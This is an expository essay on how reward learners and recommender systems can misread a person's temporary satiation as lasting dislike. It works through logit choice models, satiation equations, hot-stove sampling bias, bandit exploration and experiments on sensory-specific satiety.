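# Telling satiation apart from dislike when learning rewards from choices

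## Satiation, dislike and learning values from choices

People turn down things they dislike, but also things they like and have had too much of lately. Suppose two users of a music streaming service skip the same song. It is a favourite of the first user, who has played it every day this week, while the second cannot stand it. The service logs the same event for both, and that event is all a system has for estimating their tastes from the log. If the system gives each song one fixed value per listener, it can record the first user's temporary fatigue as lasting dislike.

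*The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) contains 160 million Spotify listening sessions but little information that could separate satiation from dislike. Each row gives roughly how much of the track the listener played, whether they paused beforehand or scrubbed through it, the date and hour, and what started and ended playback, but no reason for a skip. The rows have an identifier for the session but not for the listener, and sessions stop at 20 tracks, so a researcher cannot check whether the same person played the song on an earlier day.

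Researchers know that skips are ambiguous. In *Why People Skip Music?*, Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023) point out that a listener may skip a song they like because they recently heard it elsewhere. They add that skips are often the only information a music recommender gets. In practice, skips therefore tend to count against a song. In *Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems*, Hanna (2017) used one month of logs from about 470,000 users and defined "implicit dislike" as stopping a track before 30 seconds at least once and never playing it for longer. About 30% of listener-track pairs met this definition. Hanna calls the definition debatable and used only one month of logs to limit the effect of changing tastes. But those logs also leave out earlier plays that could show that a listener had tired of a song. For example, if the logs cover only September,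 someone who played a song daily in August counts as disliking it if their only September play was a skip before 30 seconds.

Learned systems can also fail to separate satiation from dislike. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) trained a recommender on data from the internet radio service Pandora, with 13 skips for every thumbs-down in the training set. Their model learns one vector (a list of numbers) for each type of feedback. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated, "skip" scored 0.82 against thumbs-down and only 0.16 against thumbs-up. Mei and colleagues note that people skip songs they have thumbed up when they hear them too often, but their model adds the same "skip" vector whether the listener is tired of a song or dislikes it. The 0.82 is decent evidence that skips on Pandora, taken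 together, resemble rejections, but it can't be used to tell whether any one skip was a rejection.

### Satiation, dislike and wear-out

Satiation is a temporary fall in how much a person wants something, caused by having had it recently or often. An exposure is one occasion on which the person consumes the thing or a system shows it to them. The psychologist Joseph Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines satiation more broadly as the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption, as when a once-loved song makes a person want to change the radio station. Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, call the general pattern hedonic decline. Neither definition requires the enjoyment to return. The narrower definition includes "temporary" because the return of enjoyment matters when a system has to decide whether to offer the song again.

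Dislike is a low value that stays low however long the person has gone without the thing. Wear-out is a fall in value that repetition causes and time does not reverse. Marketers use the word for advertisements that lose their effect after many showings, usually without saying whether a long rest would restore it. A worn-out song and a disliked song look the same today, but the listener once valued the worn-out song highly.

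Base value is what a thing is worth to a person who has not had it lately, and current value is what it is worth now, given recent exposures. Recovery is the return of current value towards base value during a gap without exposure. Satiation lowers current value but not base value, wear-out lowers base value, and in dislike the base value is low regardless of recent exposure. Redden makes a similar point about the word "chocoholic", arguing that a strong desire at one moment depends on how much the person has had, how varied it was and how long ago they had it, so it is a poor basis for assigning anyone a lasting trait.

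Slow recovery can be hard to tell apart from wear-out in practice. In one experiment that Redden describes, people who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times showed little recovery three weeks later, but participants enjoyed it as much as ever once the experimenters asked them to recall other artists they had heard in the meantime. An observer who saw only the first result would have had reason to call the song worn out.

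Satiation can temporarily push the current value of something pleasant below zero, where zero is the value of having nothing. A person tired of a song would then rather have silence. *Sensory pleasure* (Cabanac, 1979) describes how the same stimulus can arouse pleasure or displeasure depending on a person's internal state, an effect that the physiologist Michel Cabanac named alliesthesia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure similarly notes that a person may sometimes not enjoy a typically pleasant sensation even though the sensation itself remains much the same. So the fan who winces at the opening bars may be feeling real aversion, but the wince proves neither dislike nor satiation. Cabanac also counts acquired food aversions as alliesthesia, and those need not pass with a few days' rest.

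### How a system learns values from choices

A reward learner is any system that infers what a person values from what the person does or chooses. Most such systems rest on the logit rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability of choice. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of two options, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in value. If A and B have equal values, the person picks A 50% of the time. If A's value is higher by 1, the person picks it about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

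*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the derivation of this rule to Daniel McFadden's work in economics in the 1970s. Each time a person chooses, they value each option at its stable value plus a random shock, which they feel but an observer cannot see. They pick the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the formula above. The size of the shocks sets the unit in which the observer measures value. As the shocks shrink towards zero, the person comes to choose the option with the higher stable value every time.

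The standard model cannot treat satiation as one of those shocks, although satiation also affects a person's choices in ways an observer may not see. The model assumes that shocks are independent from one occasion to the next, but satiation carries over. A person who is tired of a song at noon is probably still tired of it at one o'clock.

The logit rule also limits what choices can show, because it depends only on differences between the options' values. Adding ten to the value of every option leaves each probability the same. To call a value "below zero", an analyst must first fix the value of one option, and the natural one to fix is taking nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that this step is not harmless. If the fixed value is wrong, a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

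A reward model is a learned function that scores options, which developers then use to train or steer another system. To build one for a language model, developers typically show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the usual method. Each data point consists of a context x, a preferred response and a rejected one. The reward model gives each response y a score r(x, y). The logit rule, called the Bradley-Terry model in this setting, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down, and the push is larger when the model gave the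 recorded choice a low probability. If people pick A over B in three comparisons out of four, the gap between their scores settles at the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute amount of value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) equates it with the binary logit model that economists fit by maximum likelihood. It adds that when many people supply the comparisons, the resulting single score depends on how the developers sampled and pooled them.

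A reward model can represent satiation only if the context x includes the person's recent exposures. The score of a song can then drop after five plays and rise again after a week without it. If x leaves out recent exposures, the song gets the same score whatever came before, and the reward model is a fixed-value learner. The omission is not obvious during training. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the data do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the training target is the closest approximation the model can express, with more frequent pairs weighted more heavily.

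Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write that function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000 to instead watch someone who does the task well and look for a reward function that would make their behaviour sensible.

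The formal model is a sequence of steps. At each step, a person in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow, and the most widely used versions apply the logit rule to this total. Future value matters for skips because a listener might pass over a favourite tonight to keep it fresh for a party tomorrow. One common algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, works out how a person with that reward would behave, compares the result with the record and adjusts the guess until the two match on average. The method can be used on large datasets. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. As with a reward model, though, the designer has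 to decide whether the state includes what the person has recently had. Many different reward functions can also explain the same behaviour.

### The satiation equations

To put satiation into a reward learner, a designer needs a rule for how it builds up and fades. A simple one comes from Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, who developed it for bandit algorithms, programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Leaving out the random noise that they add at each step, the rule has two lines:

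s(t) = g × (s(t−1) + u(t−1))

v(t) = b − k × s(t)

Here t counts time steps, such as days or songs, and s(t) is the person's satiation with one item at step t, starting at zero. The term u(t−1) is 1 if the person was exposed to the item at the previous step and 0 otherwise. The share of satiation retained from one step to the next is g, where 0 ≤ g < 1. In the second line, v(t) is the item's current value, b is its base value, and k ≥ 0 is the value lost per unit of satiation.

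Satiation at each step is a fraction g of the sum of satiation and exposure at the previous step, where exposure is one if the person had the item and zero otherwise. One exposure therefore adds g to satiation at the next step, g² at the step after that, and so on. Without further exposure, satiation halves at every step if g is 0.5 and about every three steps if g is 0.8. The parameters can differ from item to item. Leqi and colleagues give the example of a diner who can enjoy tacos on consecutive days but needs time to recover from a steakhouse.

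Under unbroken exposure, satiation s levels off at g / (1 − g), so current value v approaches b − k × g / (1 − g). If k × g / (1 − g) is larger than b, enough repetition will push a liked item's value below zero. With b = 3, g = 0.8 and k = 1.5, one of the settings that Leqi and colleagues plot, the limit is −3. Once the exposures stop, s shrinks towards zero and v rises back to b.

These equations represent dislike as a low or negative b. Because b is constant, they cannot represent wear-out, which would require b to fall with exposure. The equations also leave out tastes that grow with familiarity, which Redden lists as an exception to satiation, and the effect of eating one food on the appetite for others with the same flavour, which it dulls. They are a first approximation, with the advantage that each symbol has a plain meaning.

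Putting v(t) into the logit rule, with skipping worth zero, gives the probability that a listener lets the song play. Suppose the fan has b = 3 and enough satiation to lower the current value to −1, while the listener who cannot stand the song has b = −1 and no satiation. Both let it play about 27% of the time. After a month without the song, the fan's probability has returned to about 95%, while the other listener's is still about 27%.

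## How a fixed-value learner turns satiation into dislike

Suppose song A has a base value of 3 for one listener and song B is always worth 1. A satiates quickly, with k = 3 and g = 0.5, one of the two settings for which Leqi and colleagues plot their satiation rule. A streaming service starts A at every step, and the listener either lets it play or switches to B. To keep the arithmetic simple, hearing the start of A counts as a full exposure even if the listener switches.

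A's current value then halves at each step, from 3 to 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on, tending to 0. Under the logit rule, the chance that the listener keeps A is 88% at the first step, then falls to 62%, 44% and 35%, tending to 27%. From the third step on, the listener is more likely to switch than to stay, although A would again be the better song after a rest.

A learner that gives each song one fixed value can reproduce a 27% chance of keeping A only if A's value minus B's is the natural logarithm of 0.27/0.73, or about −1. If it is fitted to the later choices, it therefore puts A one unit below B, although a rested A is two units above B. Including the early choices only partly corrects this error. The listener keeps A about 40% of the time on average over the first ten steps, which still puts A 0.4 below B, and the estimated difference falls towards −1 as more choices are recorded.

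The listener dislikes song D, which is always worth 0. They keep D over B 27% of the time at every step, the same rate as for A once its value has settled, so more records of the same kind cannot separate the two songs. A fixed-value learner gives both the same estimate, which is right for D but three units too low for A.

A break does separate the two songs. After four steps without exposure, A is back at 2.81 and the listener keeps it 86% of the time, but the learner still predicts 27% for both.

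The learner fits its data correctly. Frequent pairs count for more, as Pukdee and colleagues' result implies, and when a service plays A constantly, most of the pairs that include A come from a satiated listener. The error comes from the common assumption that preferences are fixed. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) observes that much research on recommender systems makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recommenders that show people too much of the same thing, similarly criticizes systems for usually equating satisfaction with underlying interest, even for items they have overexposed.

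### What sets the size of the error

The learner underestimates A's base value by k × s, where s is the satiation at the moments when the service recorded the choices. If exposures come every n steps, the last one contributes gⁿ to s, the one before it g²ⁿ, and so on. The sum of this series is

s = gⁿ / (1 − gⁿ)

which for n = 1 is the g / (1 − g) of unbroken exposure. The table gives the resulting error for k = 1. For any other k, multiply by k.

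| Steps from one exposure to the next | g = 0.5 | g = 0.8 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Song A has k = 3 and g = 0.5. If the service plays it every second step instead of every step, the error falls from 3 to 1. The listener now keeps A 73% of the time, and the learner correctly ranks it above B, though by one unit instead of two. At every fourth step, the error is only 0.2 and hardly matters. So a fixed-value learner can work well for things that people have rarely relative to how fast they recover.

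When recovery is slow, even infrequent exposure can cause a large error. If a step is a day, weekly exposure with g = 0.5 leaves almost no satiation by the next play. With g = 0.9 and k = 3, the weekly error is 2.75, nearly as large as the error from playing A every day. A designer who knows only how often someone had a thing therefore can't tell how much to trust the estimate.

People play their favourites most, and recommenders offer what they score highest, so the error tends to be largest for the things people like best. Suppose a second song has a base value of 2 and the same k and g as A, and the service plays A at every step but the second song only every fourth step. The learner values the second song at 1.8 and A at 0, although the listener prefers A by a full unit when both songs are rested.

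### How the error spreads to similar songs

In a common approach that Curmei and colleagues describe, a recommender keeps a vector of features for each item and a vector of tastes for each user, rather than a separate number for every song and listener. It predicts a user's rating of an item by taking the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

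In each pair of numbers below, the first is for how danceable a song is and the second is for how much singing it has. A listener with tastes (3, 1) gives a score of 3 to a pure dance track with features (1, 0), and 3.1 to a dance song with some singing, (0.9, 0.4). The service then plays the pure dance track until its current value is 0. To fit the new choices, the learner has to change its estimate of the listener's tastes, and the smallest change that works is from (3, 1) to (0, 1). This lowers the score of the dance song with singing from 3.1 to 0.4, even if the listener has never heard it. A song with singing and no dance element, (0, 1), keeps its score of 1 and now ranks first.

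The learner could in principle lower the track's features instead. But systems may update item vectors less often than user vectors, as Curmei and colleagues note. One listener's skips would also barely move a vector estimated from thousands of people. If many people tire of a hit in the same month, though, the song's vector could shift, and the system would then mark the song down for people who have not heard it yet.

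Some of this spread is accurate, at least for a while. Gao and colleagues give the example of a user who likes dancing and enjoys a recommended dance song, but is bored after dozens of them. Her boredom covers the whole category, so a system would be right to play her fewer dance songs that evening. But a fixed taste vector cannot restore the category once the boredom has passed. The size of the spread also depends on how similar two songs are in the model's features, and the listener's satiation need not carry over in the same proportion.

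People also generalise from bad experiences, perhaps more than from good ones. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that negative information transfers to similar things more readily than positive information. The inner product has no such asymmetry. One well-received dance song would raise the predicted rewards of the others as easily as one song the listener had tired of lowered them, but only if the system still plays dance songs.

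### Giving recent choices more weight

An obvious fix is to give old data less weight. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse two ways to do this. A discounted learner multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor below 1 at each step. A sliding-window learner averages only a fixed number of the most recent steps. Both do well when values really drift. In one of their simulations, one option's chance of giving a reward cycles smoothly above and below that of another option, whose chance stays constant. Both learners follow the cycle, while a standard learner that weights all its data equally fails to identify which option is currently better.

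Recent ratings do track the fall in A's value. If, for simplicity, the listener rates each play at its current value, four plays might be rated 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The plain average is then 1.41, while a learner that moves its estimate halfway to each new rating is at 0.94. A fifth play in a row would be worth 0.19, so the second estimate is closer. But if A instead rests for four steps after the fourth play, its value recovers to about 2.8, and the second estimate is further off, by 1.9 against 1.4. The second learner tracks the fall better because it gives less weight to the early ratings, but those ratings are the best evidence of A's base value.

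While A rests, its discounted average stays the same, because each step without a play shrinks the weighted sum of ratings and the total weight by the same factor. In a sliding window, the old plays eventually drop out and leave no estimate at all. Both of Garivier and Moulines' algorithms add a bonus to options with little recent data, which will eventually bring A back. But the bonus depends only on uncertainty, so it would bring back D just as readily. When A returns and earns a rating near 3, the learner raises its estimate and then fails to predict the next fall.

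The underlying mismatch is that Garivier and Moulines consider values that change at unknown moments whatever the learner does, while under satiation an option's value falls when the learner offers it and recovers when the learner stops. *Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (2020) treats a closer case, in which an option's reward depends on how often the learner has recently chosen it. It uses discounted and sliding-window learners for comparison, and remarks that most algorithms for changing rewards have focused on settings without dramatic changes. A's value, by contrast, falls by half in a single step.

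### First exposures produce the opposite error

If the log contains only first plays, satiation doesn't affect it. The learner infers A's base value exactly, at two units above B's, but wrongly applies it to every later play. It predicts that ten plays of A in a row will be worth 30 to the listener, but they are worth only about 6. Ten plays of B are worth 10, and alternating the two, starting with A, is worth about 16.

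A single fixed value for A can lead to two mistakes. With A at 3, the service plays only A and collects 6, and with A at 0, it plays only B and collects 10. No fixed value for A makes a service that always plays the highest-valued song alternate between them. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) makes the general point that the best single option played throughout is a poor benchmark for an algorithm when an option's value depends on the time since it last appeared.

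Their example is a shopping site that learns that televisions sell well to a user and keeps suggesting them after the user has bought one. The value of another television drops at once and may return only when the first wears out. In another of their examples, a viewer who stops watching a series may lose interest in it, so a designer can't assume that a rest helps.

Overvaluing first exposures also favours new songs. A new song's only rating is unsatiated, while the ratings for old favourites come largely from repeated plays. Suppose a new song has a base value of 2 and the learner's estimate for A has fallen to 0. The learner then rates the new song two units higher and plays it heavily in place of A. If the listener becomes satiated with it in the same way, its estimate also falls, and another new song replaces it. A service could work through much of its catalogue this way, treating each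 replacement as a change in the listener's taste.

### Why the error lasts

So far the service has played A on a fixed schedule. Now it chooses, playing whichever song has the higher average rating so far, and the listener again rates each play at its current value. The service has tried each song once, with a rating of 3 for A and 1 for B, so it plays A. A's average falls from 3 to 2.25, 1.75, 1.41, 1.16 and, after the sixth play, 0.98, which is below B's average of 1. The service then switches to B, and because B's average stays at 1, it never plays A again.

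A's estimate stops changing at 0.98. Four steps later, A's actual value is 2.8. The service is now passing up nearly two units at every step because two averages differ by 0.02, and it can't receive any data that would change this. For a learner that moves its estimate halfway to each new rating, the estimate stops changing sooner, after the fourth play, at 0.94.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this kind of trap the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells the Mark Twain story behind the name, in which a cat sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. A learner who overrates an option picks it again and discovers the mistake,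 but a learner who underrates it avoids it and so doesn't correct the estimate. They use this bias to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and novelty, without assuming that they dislike either.

In their account, the first bad impression comes from bad luck or a risky option. Twain's lid is closer to satiation, because it really was too hot at the time and later cooled. Satiation also makes the bad impression close to certain. An unlucky draw may not happen, but a service that plays a quickly satiating song at every step will always lower that song's rating.

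The bias can arise even when the learner never avoids an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. After a first average of 1, the ten extra draws bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, the single extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. Early disappointments therefore affect the final average more than early successes. If the payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overall average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. A service that plays a song less often after skips, without dropping it, would have a milder version of the same bias.

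*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version for data collected by an algorithm that favours options that have done well. The proof requires two conditions. A better record for an option must never make the algorithm less likely to choose it, and when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's record must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected value of each option's recorded average at a fixed time is at or below the option's true mean. It is strictly below whenever the option's own results affect how often the algorithm tries it.

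Their smallest example takes three draws. Two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. The algorithm tries each once, then retries the one that paid more, choosing the first if they tie. The first two draws have four equally likely outcomes. If the first option pays 0 and the second pays 1, the first isn't drawn again and its average stays at 0. Otherwise the first option gets a second draw, and its expected average is 0.25 if both options paid 0 and 0.75 in each of the two outcomes where it paid 1. Its expected average across all four outcomes is 0.4375, which is below its true mean of 0.5.

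The theorem assumes that each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which isn't true under satiation. It therefore can't be used to calculate the error for song A, and neither can the correction that Nie and colleagues propose, which adjusts for how the algorithm selected its data. The asymmetry still occurs under satiation, but the bias no longer disappears in the long run, as Denrell notes it does with fixed distributions. More draws from a fixed distribution bring an option's average closer to the truth, whereas more frequent plays of a song that satiates bring its average closer to the satiated value. A lucky early rating for A therefore leads to extra plays, which push the estimate below the true base value.

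An average taken from a log can also be biased upward. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call Nie and colleagues' result misleading for practitioners because it applies only when the option and the time are both fixed in advance. Stopping when the results look good, or choosing to report the best performer, pushes the average up. For example, if an experimenter keeps trying an option that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success, the expected average is 0.69. So the songs that a service has dropped are probably better than their recorded averages, while the average for the song currently at the top of the list may well be too high.

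Denrell considers a more careful learner, a Bayesian one that starts from a correct prior and gives small samples less weight. Averaged over many such learners, the beliefs have no bias. But if good early results lead to larger samples, most of the learners still end up below the mean, even though their model of the world is right, and a minority with estimates well above it make up the difference. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) studies people who wrongly expect luck to reverse and whose own decisions to stop searching limit what they observe. In that setting, people with a correct model reach correct beliefs in the long run whatever the payoffs are, but the payoffs affect what people with the wrong model end up believing, and subsidising longer search makes their beliefs more accurate. A fixed-value learner has the wrong model of a satiating song, and its estimate depends in a similar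 way on when it stops: 3 after one play of A, 1.41 after four and 0.98 after six.

The same trap can increase the appeal of novelty. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* points out that people avoid what has disappointed them, so undeserved bad impressions build up for familiar options but have had no time to form for new ones. Two experiments, with 769 and 805 participants, supported the prediction that people rate a new option above an older one with the same payoffs. A recommender that learns from these people would add its own bias towards novelty to theirs.

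Experiments suggest that people don't always fall into the trap. Vanlooy and colleagues had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, which participants believed were random, 12 came from one bag and 4 from the other, an imbalance meant to create a false impression that one bag was better. Participants then chose freely. When the outcomes were a gain or nothing, the researchers found no lasting bias among the 300 participants. When the outcomes were a loss or nothing, they found signs of bias in both participants' choices and their estimates of what each bag contained. Picking among songs one mostly enjoys is more like the gain condition, so listeners may avoid the trap, but a service that always plays the song with the highest average will still get stuck.

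People may also fail to return to something that has improved for other reasons. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants were slower to adapt when an option they were not choosing got better than when the change went the other way. They picked the better option 44% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. When they were also shown what the unchosen option would have paid, the figures were 52% and 64%, so missing information seems to explain only part of the gap. If listeners behave the same way with songs, some will leave a recovered favourite unplayed even when they are free to try it, and the log will contain another stretch without A.

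### What exploration buys and what it costs

Exploration reduces the bias, because a service that plays a random song now and then will sooner or later play A again and detect that it has recovered. In simulations with fixed values, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy algorithm, which always takes the option with the best average, with one that favours options it has tried less. The second had smaller biases, and its bias for the best option soon went to zero, while the greedy algorithm's levelled off. But for the weaker options, the bias could persist for a long time under both.

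Suppose the service in the example picks between A and B at random in 10% of steps. A then comes up by chance once every 20 steps on average, and that gap is usually long enough for it to recover fully. The new rating of 3 lifts A's average from 0.98 to 1.27, above B's. The service goes back to playing A at every step, and after five more plays the average is at 0.98 again. The estimate is no longer frozen, but the service now alternates between playing A too much and not playing it at all. Each run of six plays is worth 5.9 in total, slightly less than six plays of B, so the exploration has not benefited the listener.

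A learner that forgets quickly does better here. If its estimate moves halfway to each new rating, it drops A after four plays instead of six, before the worst of the decline, and each run totals 5.6, compared with 4 for four plays of B. Counting the waits between runs, the listener gets about 1.07 per step. Playing A every third step and B in between would give about 1.52. Each random play of A after a long gap is rated near 3, which is the information needed to find this better schedule, but a learner with one value per song mixes those ratings with all the others.

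Fast forgetting can also make the original trap worse. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* varies two settings in a standard learning model, the weight on recent experience and how strictly the learner picks the option that looks best. The hot stove effect appears when either is high. Denrell proves that the bias survives in a learner that gives the latest result extra weight, if the learner samples an option more when its impression of that option is better. Denrell and March report that the bias shrinks when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, because such a learner is less likely to reject a good option on little evidence. They add that the same learner also stays longer with poor options that will not improve.

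In a recommender, the listener bears part of the loss from random plays, which bring back D as well as A. Every play of D instead of B loses one unit, and a song that the listener hates, worth −2, loses three. Random plays also rarely reach any particular song in a large catalogue. With 1,000 songs and a random pick in 10% of steps, each song comes up by chance about once in 10,000 steps. A service can choose more carefully which songs to offer again, but it needs some idea of which ones are likely to have recovered.

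Garivier and Moulines measure regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of always choosing the best current option. They compare a learner's regret over T steps when nothing changes with its average regret when one of the poorer options becomes the best for a stretch at an unknown time. They show that, within a wide range of exploration rates, the product of the two is at least a constant times T, so a learner can keep one small only by letting the other grow. Standard algorithms have regret of order log T when nothing changes, which is about 9 for 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. Their regret with a change is then of order T / log T, or about 1,100. A learner that balances the two can hope for about the square root of T in each case, which is 100.

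Their simulations show the delay. Over 10,000 steps, one option pays off 50% of the time throughout, while another pays off 40% of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it pays off 90%. A standard learner detects the improvement quickly because it had tried that option so rarely that its estimate was still very uncertain. After step 5,000, it takes a very long time to return to the first option. The discounted and sliding-window learners waste much less time at both changes.

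A learner that forgets old data must also choose how much to forget. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) tests learners that guess each option's value at random, with more plausible values guessed more often, and finds that ignoring old data helps after abrupt changes. But learners that used the smallest windows of recent data explored too much and ended with more regret. For a satiating song, the best window would also depend on how quickly the listener recovers. A window that suits a song they can enjoy again tomorrow would be too short for one that needs a month.

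## How satiation builds up and fades in people

Psychologists measure satiation directly by asking people to rate something before and after they have had a lot of it. Much of this work uses food, because experimenters can control what someone eats and when. Experiments with songs and photographs are rarer and mostly last less than an hour.

### Sensory-specific satiety

People who have eaten their fill of one food usually still want others. *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) tested this with 32 students who came to the laboratory for lunch. Each student tasted eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, raisins and white bread, and rated them from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). They then ate as much as they wanted of one randomly chosen food and rated all eight again 2 and 20 minutes after the meal.

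At 2 minutes, the rating of the eaten food had fallen by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.27 for the other seven foods. At 20 minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. Researchers use the term sensory-specific satiety for this larger drop in the rating of the food just eaten. It appeared for every food except roast beef, which the students still found pleasant after eating. However, only four students ate each food.

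A second experiment linked the ratings to behaviour. Twenty-four students ate either sausages or cheese on crackers for lunch, then got an unexpected second course. They ate an average of 1,394 kJ in that course if it was the same food and 2,937 kJ if it was the other one. The more a student's liking for a food had dropped, the less of it they ate in the second course relative to the first (a rank correlation of 0.68). But *The time course of sensory specific satiety* reports that people ate similar amounts in the second course whether or not the food was new, even though their liking had again fallen most for the food they had eaten. The fall in liking is therefore better established than its effect on how much people eat next.

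Satiation also affected foods that the students had only tasted. Eating sausages lowered their liking for chicken, though less than it lowered their liking for sausages. Both lunches tended to raise their liking for sweet foods such as cookies and bananas. The satiation equations don't cover either effect.

Calories seem to explain little of the drop. *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding* cites an experiment in which cyclamate, a sweetener without calories, made sugar solutions less pleasant by nearly as much as glucose did. Rolls, Rowe and Rolls (1982), in *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior*, gave people chocolates that differed only in colour, and the colour they had eaten became less pleasant to taste than the other colours did. The amount eaten does matter. In *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* (2003), 36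 women drank three versions of a milk-based food on different days. One version doubled the volume without adding energy, and another doubled both. Volume affected satiety more than energy did. A designer who applies the equations to food should therefore let u, which is 1 for any exposure and 0 for none, vary with portion size.

Liking for a food can also decline over months. Rolls and de Waal (1985, *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety*) studied 48 Ethiopian men in a refugee settlement in Sudan. Half had eaten the settlement's regular diet for about six months and half for two days. All tasted three of the regular foods (a millet pancake, beans and milk made from powder) and three comparable foods from a local market. On the same scale from −2 to +2, the men who had been there for months rated the regular foods at 0.28 on average and the market foods at 1.31. The newcomers rated the regular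 foods at 1.31 and the market foods at 1.29.

Both groups had eaten the regular foods for the previous two days, so satiation from recent meals can't explain the difference. The long-stay men also rated the market foods as highly as the newcomers did, which makes a general loss of pleasure in eating unlikely. In earlier studies with more varied menus, lasting 18 and 37 days, people tired of tinned meats and vegetables but not of staples such as bread and milk. In the settlement, even the staples lost their appeal. But Rolls and de Waal did not test the men again after a break from the diet, so their result could be either slow satiation or wear-out.

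### How the rate of consumption matters

A one-minute pause between songs can determine whether people prefer variety or repetition. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) asked 106 people from an online panel to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some participants then heard their top song nine times, while others heard a mix of all three for a total of nine plays. In each group, the songs played either back to back or with one-minute gaps.

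When the songs came back to back, people who heard the mix enjoyed the session more than people who heard only their favourite, but the reverse was true when there were gaps. Ratings after each play were consistent with this. Enjoyment of the repeated song fell substantially without gaps, but with gaps the fall was too small to be statistically significant. Overall, though, people enjoyed the sessions with gaps less than those without.

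Galak and colleagues also had students build a slideshow of 16 pictures from 12 beach photographs, with gaps of 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds between pictures. Students who chose each picture just before seeing it picked fewer different photographs when the gaps were longer, as expected if enjoyment of a photograph recovers during the gaps. The evidence for this trend is weak because the reported statistic is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test. Students who chose the whole slideshow in advance did not vary their selections with the length of the gaps.

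Galak and Redden sort the causes of declining enjoyment into three groups: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on their own experience. A full stomach belongs to the first group and the coloured chocolates probably to the second. The third would include a listener who enjoys a song less because they remember how many times they have just heard it. Anything that alters one of these causes can speed up or slow the decline, including things a consumption log doesn't record, such as what the person was thinking about.

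The decline also differs between people and between goods. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, those whose enjoyment declines steadily and those whose enjoyment drops early. One monkey in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* licked for almost as long in anticipation of blackcurrant juice throughout a session, while its licking for grape juice fell steadily. The monkeys' choices between combinations of juices changed in line with their licking. A designer would need at least a separate k, the value lost per unit of satiation, for each juice.

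### Habituation and recovery

In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus declines for reasons other than tired muscles or dulled senses. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway looks up at the first few trains and then stops. Two classic signs help to distinguish habituation from fatigue. One is recovery after rest, as when the person looks up at trains again after a fortnight's holiday. The other is dishabituation, in which a different and usually striking stimulus restores the response to the old one. For example, the person may look up at the next train after a shelf collapses in the kitchen.

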